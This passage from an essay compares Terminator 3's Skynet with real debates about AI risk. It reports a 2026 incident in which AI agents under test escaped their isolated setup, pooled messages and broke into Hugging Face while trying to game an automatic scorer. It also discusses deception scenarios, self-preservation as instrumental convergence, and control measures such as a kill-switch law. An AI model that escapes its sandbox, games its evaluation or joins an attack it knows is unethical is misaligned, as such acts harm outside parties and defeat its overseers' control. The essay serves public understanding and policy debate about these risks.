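The ending has an obvious difficulty, because Skynet seems to do damage to itself that its enemies could barely have managed. It runs on computers in offices and dorm rooms, which are mostly in or near cities, and it bombs the cities. It also wrecks the power grid, and the explosions would produce some of the electromagnetic damage that Vermeer considers as a weapon against a rogue AI.

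The best reply is that Skynet needs all those computers only until it attacks. Before then, being spread across them protects it from people who might switch it off. Afterwards few people could try, and Skynet can move to whatever survives, such as military bunkers with their own generators. It also chooses the targets, so it can spare the sites it wants to keep. Vermeer similarly warns that an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might come through an electromagnetic pulse in good condition, while people lost the power and communications they needed to fight it.

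The reply depends on Skynet being able to maintain itself. Vermeer's scenario assumes an AI that can function without human maintainers, but the film gives little reason to think Skynet could do so in 2003. The robots at CRS are armed prototypes, and the film never shows them repairing a generator or making a replacement chip. Skynet could force survivors to do the work, as its machines do in Reese's account of the future in the 1984 film, but it would have to capture them before its fuel ran out and keep them alive.

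Even if Skynet manages this, it gives up the protection John describes. With most ordinary computers destroyed or without power, it depends on a limited number of bunkers and factories, which the Resistance can attack.

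## How the film is used in arguments about AI risk

People who mention Skynet in arguments about AI usually mean the series in general or its first two films. A typical example is *In considering runaway AGI scenarios, is Terminator all that inaccurate?*, a post on the forum The Motte that defends the 1984 film as a just about plausible picture of an AI escaping control. The third film gets less attention, although a Skynet that runs on the internet is easier to compare with today's AI than a computer in a bunker.

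### Writers who discuss this film

McInnes, an officer in the Royal Australian Air Force, gives the film the most thought. He distinguishes AI from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The Terminators are autonomous weapons, while Skynet is an AI that works mostly on networks and off screen. McInnes thinks the UN talks on "killer robots" also focus too much on the machine that fires and neglect AI's influence on the rest of the targeting process.

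*James Cameron tried to warn us* (2026), an Associated Press article by Kellman and Bahr, describes the kind of system he has in mind. Israel's Lavender software scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, so it can affect who is killed even though it has no body and fires no weapons. The Israeli military says analysts and senior officers examine the targets independently.

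McInnes also considers fighting an opponent with no single location. Skynet has no core to attack, and it can share whatever it learns with every part of itself at once, while people have to teach one another. The film barely shows this, but it would matter in a long war because if one machine found a way into a shelter, all of them would know it.

McInnes's best point is that people bring habits formed on ordinary equipment to systems that learn. An aircraft gains a new ability only through more engineering, but a system that learns can acquire abilities nobody planned, and its operators may not understand how it reaches its decisions. McInnes calls the old habit "legacy thinking" and finds it in the phone call that activates Skynet. The caller asks whether Brewster will be in control, as he might about a new bomber, and takes Brewster's word for it. Unlike Skynet, most current AI models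 have weights that stay fixed while people use them. They can still surprise their developers, because training produces abilities and habits that nobody specified, and agents then meet situations that nobody tested.

McInnes treats the virus as a deliberate deception. Many military leaders have hoped for a wonder weapon, and he wonders whether Skynet studied that history and shaped the crisis to suit the man making the decision. No scene in the film supports this, but his warning about officials who already want a wonder weapon applies even if the virus began as an accident, because they need little manipulation.

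Edwards considers the ending "remarkably prescient" because a Skynet that gets into every computer is a greater threat than a supercomputer hidden underground, and because people now worry seriously about AI. The ending has become more relevant, as he says, but it was less of a prediction than he suggests, since the Slammer worm and novels such as *The Adolescence of P-1* came before the film.

Mostow told Starburst in 2023 that he thinks the film is "completely relevant". Someone working in AI had told him that the technology had an IQ of about 160 and would soon reach 260, though these figures are hard to interpret because IQ scores compare people with other people. He imagined asking such a machine what was wrong with the planet and being told that humans were the problem. He also worried about a hacker in his mother's basement, out of reach of any safeguards, and said that people have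 used every weapon they ever invented. However, countries have built thousands of hydrogen bombs and never used one in war.

### The complaint about Terminator imagery

Many people who work on AI risk dislike the comparison with Terminator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sets out the reasons in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. News stories with an armed robot at the top, it argues, combine three misconceptions:

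- **Consciousness.** A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it has feelings. What matters is what an AI does.
- **Evil.** The danger is a very capable system with the wrong goals. People who flood an anthill to build a dam don't hate ants.
- **Robots.** A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It could make money, manipulate leaders and pay people to do physical work for it.

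The robots keep appearing partly for practical reasons. In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held four workshops on stories about AI, with more than 150 experts. Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and others wrote the resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It points out that films need physical bodies to show on screen, and that journalists in a hurry use familiar pictures. Many British news stories about AI safety used an image of the Terminator.

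The report warns that false fears can distract from present problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and can lead to bad regulation. These conclusions come from discussions among informed people at workshops, which did not measure the films' effect on audiences.

The complaint about robots applies less to the third film than to its predecessors, because Judgment Day could happen much as it does without the T-X. Skynet needs a network connection, a frightened military and a general who agrees to connect it. A photograph of Brewster on the telephone would illustrate the Future of Life Institute's argument rather well. Robots still fill most of the running time, however, and anyone who remembers only the T-X will have the usual wrong idea that the danger comes from robots.

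The film does worse on consciousness. John and the Terminator both treat Skynet's self-awareness as an important event, and it seems to arrive suddenly. The plot hardly needs self-awareness, since the virus, the phone call and the launch could all stay as they are if Skynet had only learned to plan and to resist removal.

*Terminator 3* is weaker still on motive. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in *Scientific American*, asks why a sentient AI would want to take over the world. In the first two films, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to its existence. An AI might well resist being switched off for the sake of some other goal, since it can't achieve much once it is off. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, which means that systems with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring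 resources. The 2003 Skynet attacks when nobody is knowingly threatening it, and the film gives no reason, so viewers can assume that it hates humanity. Mostow's example of a machine that blames people for ruining the planet is closer to that assumption than to the Skynet of 1984.

Some critics think a very capable AI would win a war against humans at once, without decades of battles between soldiers and robots. The film partly fits this view, since Skynet gets control of the missiles without having to fight for them. But John survives to lead a long war that people can win, as the series requires.

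### The case for using the comparison anyway

A blogger called skluug made the best-known reply in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022). The case for worrying about AI, as skluug summarizes it, is that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, which is also the premise of Terminator. Insisting that the danger is nothing like the films and then describing machines wiping out humanity will only confuse the listener.

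skluug also defends Skynet's motive with the dialogue of the 1984 and 1991 films, in which it acts from self-preservation. Critics who accuse it of loathing humanity may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine compares people to a plague. This defence is sound for those two films but doesn't carry over to the third, for the reason above.

Some researchers' scenarios are closer to Skynet than press accounts suggest. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in *Vox* that an AI disaster would not look like Terminator, and drew on scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied, in a comment that skluug quotes, that it included control of the military. If the virus was a ruse, Skynet in the 2003 film has influence in both senses, because it gains control of the military by deceiving officials.

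As evidence that fiction can help, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in 1998, and support grew for finding dangerous asteroids. But astronomers had recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the films weren't the only reason. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

In *followup on terminator*, skluug responds to the objections by withdrawing the charge that rejecting the comparison is "fundamentally dishonest" and accepting that the original post should have dealt with the killer robots. One commenter argued that engineers and officials decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time, and that a film about time-travelling cyborgs can put them off in the first minute. But another, Aryeh Englander, had found when explaining AI risk that people easily set aside the time travel,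 and that the association with the film made the danger feel more real to them.

All of this is personal experience, and another commenter suggested testing the messages on audiences. Until someone does, the comparison seems most useful for introducing the subject to people who would otherwise not listen, provided the speaker corrects it promptly. The Royal Society's report likewise suggests that researchers start with familiar stories and then explain what is implausible about them. The third film needs less correction than the others on where the AI is and how it gains power, but more on why it attacks.

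### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this on July 21, and Kellman and Bahr report that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for July 22. They write that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and they retell the plots of the first two films. The Skynet of the 2003 film is closer to what happened, but the differences are still large.

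The most detailed study of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days and obtained about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

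About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got into part of the company's live systems and took some private data and code. By contrast, Skynet in the 2003 film runs on millions of servers, according to John's closing narration, and starts a nuclear war.

The agents' cooperation resembles the film more closely than the damage does. After some agents shared an early success, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing and joined in within hours. This is a slower version of the shared learning McInnes describes. The agents also duplicated work and quarrelled over shared equipment. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* criticizes fiction for imagining AI as "one monolithic sentient being", and these agents behaved more like a crowd.

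The agents were trying to get a good score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to cheat. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and thought they were after the test's answers. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They didn't need the attack even to cheat, because they could already produce answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

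The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway, partly to help the others. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. So there was no hatred of people, and the agents' actions can be explained without supposing that they were conscious. The Future of Life Institute was right about both. Vice's advice to worry more about the people behind AI than about the AI itself fits less well, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, although its staff did train the main model to be highly persistent and run it with fewer safeguards.

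The models ran on OpenAI's computers and operated parts of Hugging Face's systems from there, much as Skynet controls distant machines in the first two films. In Terminator 3, by contrast, Skynet is spread across the internet and would keep running if its developer's building lost power.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on July 13. The attack had already weakened because many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time on July 12. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company also replaced the affected passwords and access keys and reported the attack to law enforcement.

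OpenAI took longer. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on July 19 led staff to suspicious activity on the company's systems, which they linked to Hugging Face the next day. They stopped the tests, and by July 23 they had reported that the whole family of models was shut down and had locked away the weights. On July 29 they found another version still in use and shut it down. The leftover version slightly resembles the backup files that the Connors missed in the film, although OpenAI knew whose computers to search.

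OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On June 27 an alert led its staff to agents misusing an internal service during the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the company found that agents had taken over the service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The attack began within days. Unlike Brewster, who is forced to act by an emergency, the people involved were doing routine work and thought they had dealt with the problem.

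### Is Judgment Day inevitable?

Schwarzenegger's Terminator tells John that Judgment Day is inevitable. In the 1991 film, the Connors live by the opposite belief, that there is "no fate but what we make for ourselves". Edwards thinks the third film's ending proves that motto wrong. If the motto is also wrong about the real world, laws and treaties on AI can do little except help people survive.

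The Terminator in the third film comes from a future in which the war happened, but that doesn't show that events must go that way again. The protective Terminator of the second film also came from such a future and even knew the date of the war, but that date passed without one.

The history of CRS is a better reason for pessimism. The Connors destroyed one company's research, but the military still wanted the system, and another developer, CRS, finished it. Many people expect that if one real AI laboratory stops, a competitor will likewise carry on. This is a strong argument against relying on a raid or on one company's good intentions, but a weaker one against policy, because a law can bind every developer in a country and a treaty can cover several countries. Nobody in either film tries this. The Connors are fugitives whose story sounds insane, and the officials who could have made rules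 never learn of the danger.

The 1991 film is more hopeful, but it offers little guidance on policy either. Its heroes succeed because Miles Dyson, the engineer behind the crucial chip, believes them and helps destroy his own work. Vice doubts that today's AI industry has anyone like him. A policy that depends on such a person turning up in time is a weak one, and the third film is a fair warning against assuming that one success ends the danger.

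The raid in the second film delayed the disaster by several years, but the third film treats that time as worthless. People who knew the danger could have used it to keep Skynet off the civilian internet or to require a human decision before any launch. The comparison with nuclear weapons is encouraging, because hydrogen bombs have gone unused in war for more than seventy years, through some mixture of deterrence, agreements and luck. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops also thought that public fear of nuclear power had helped to make safety part of that industry's culture.

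*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the attack when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such a law makes sense if the models run where their developer can reach them, as OpenAI's did. In the film, it could have helped CRS only before Skynet spread to other people's computers.
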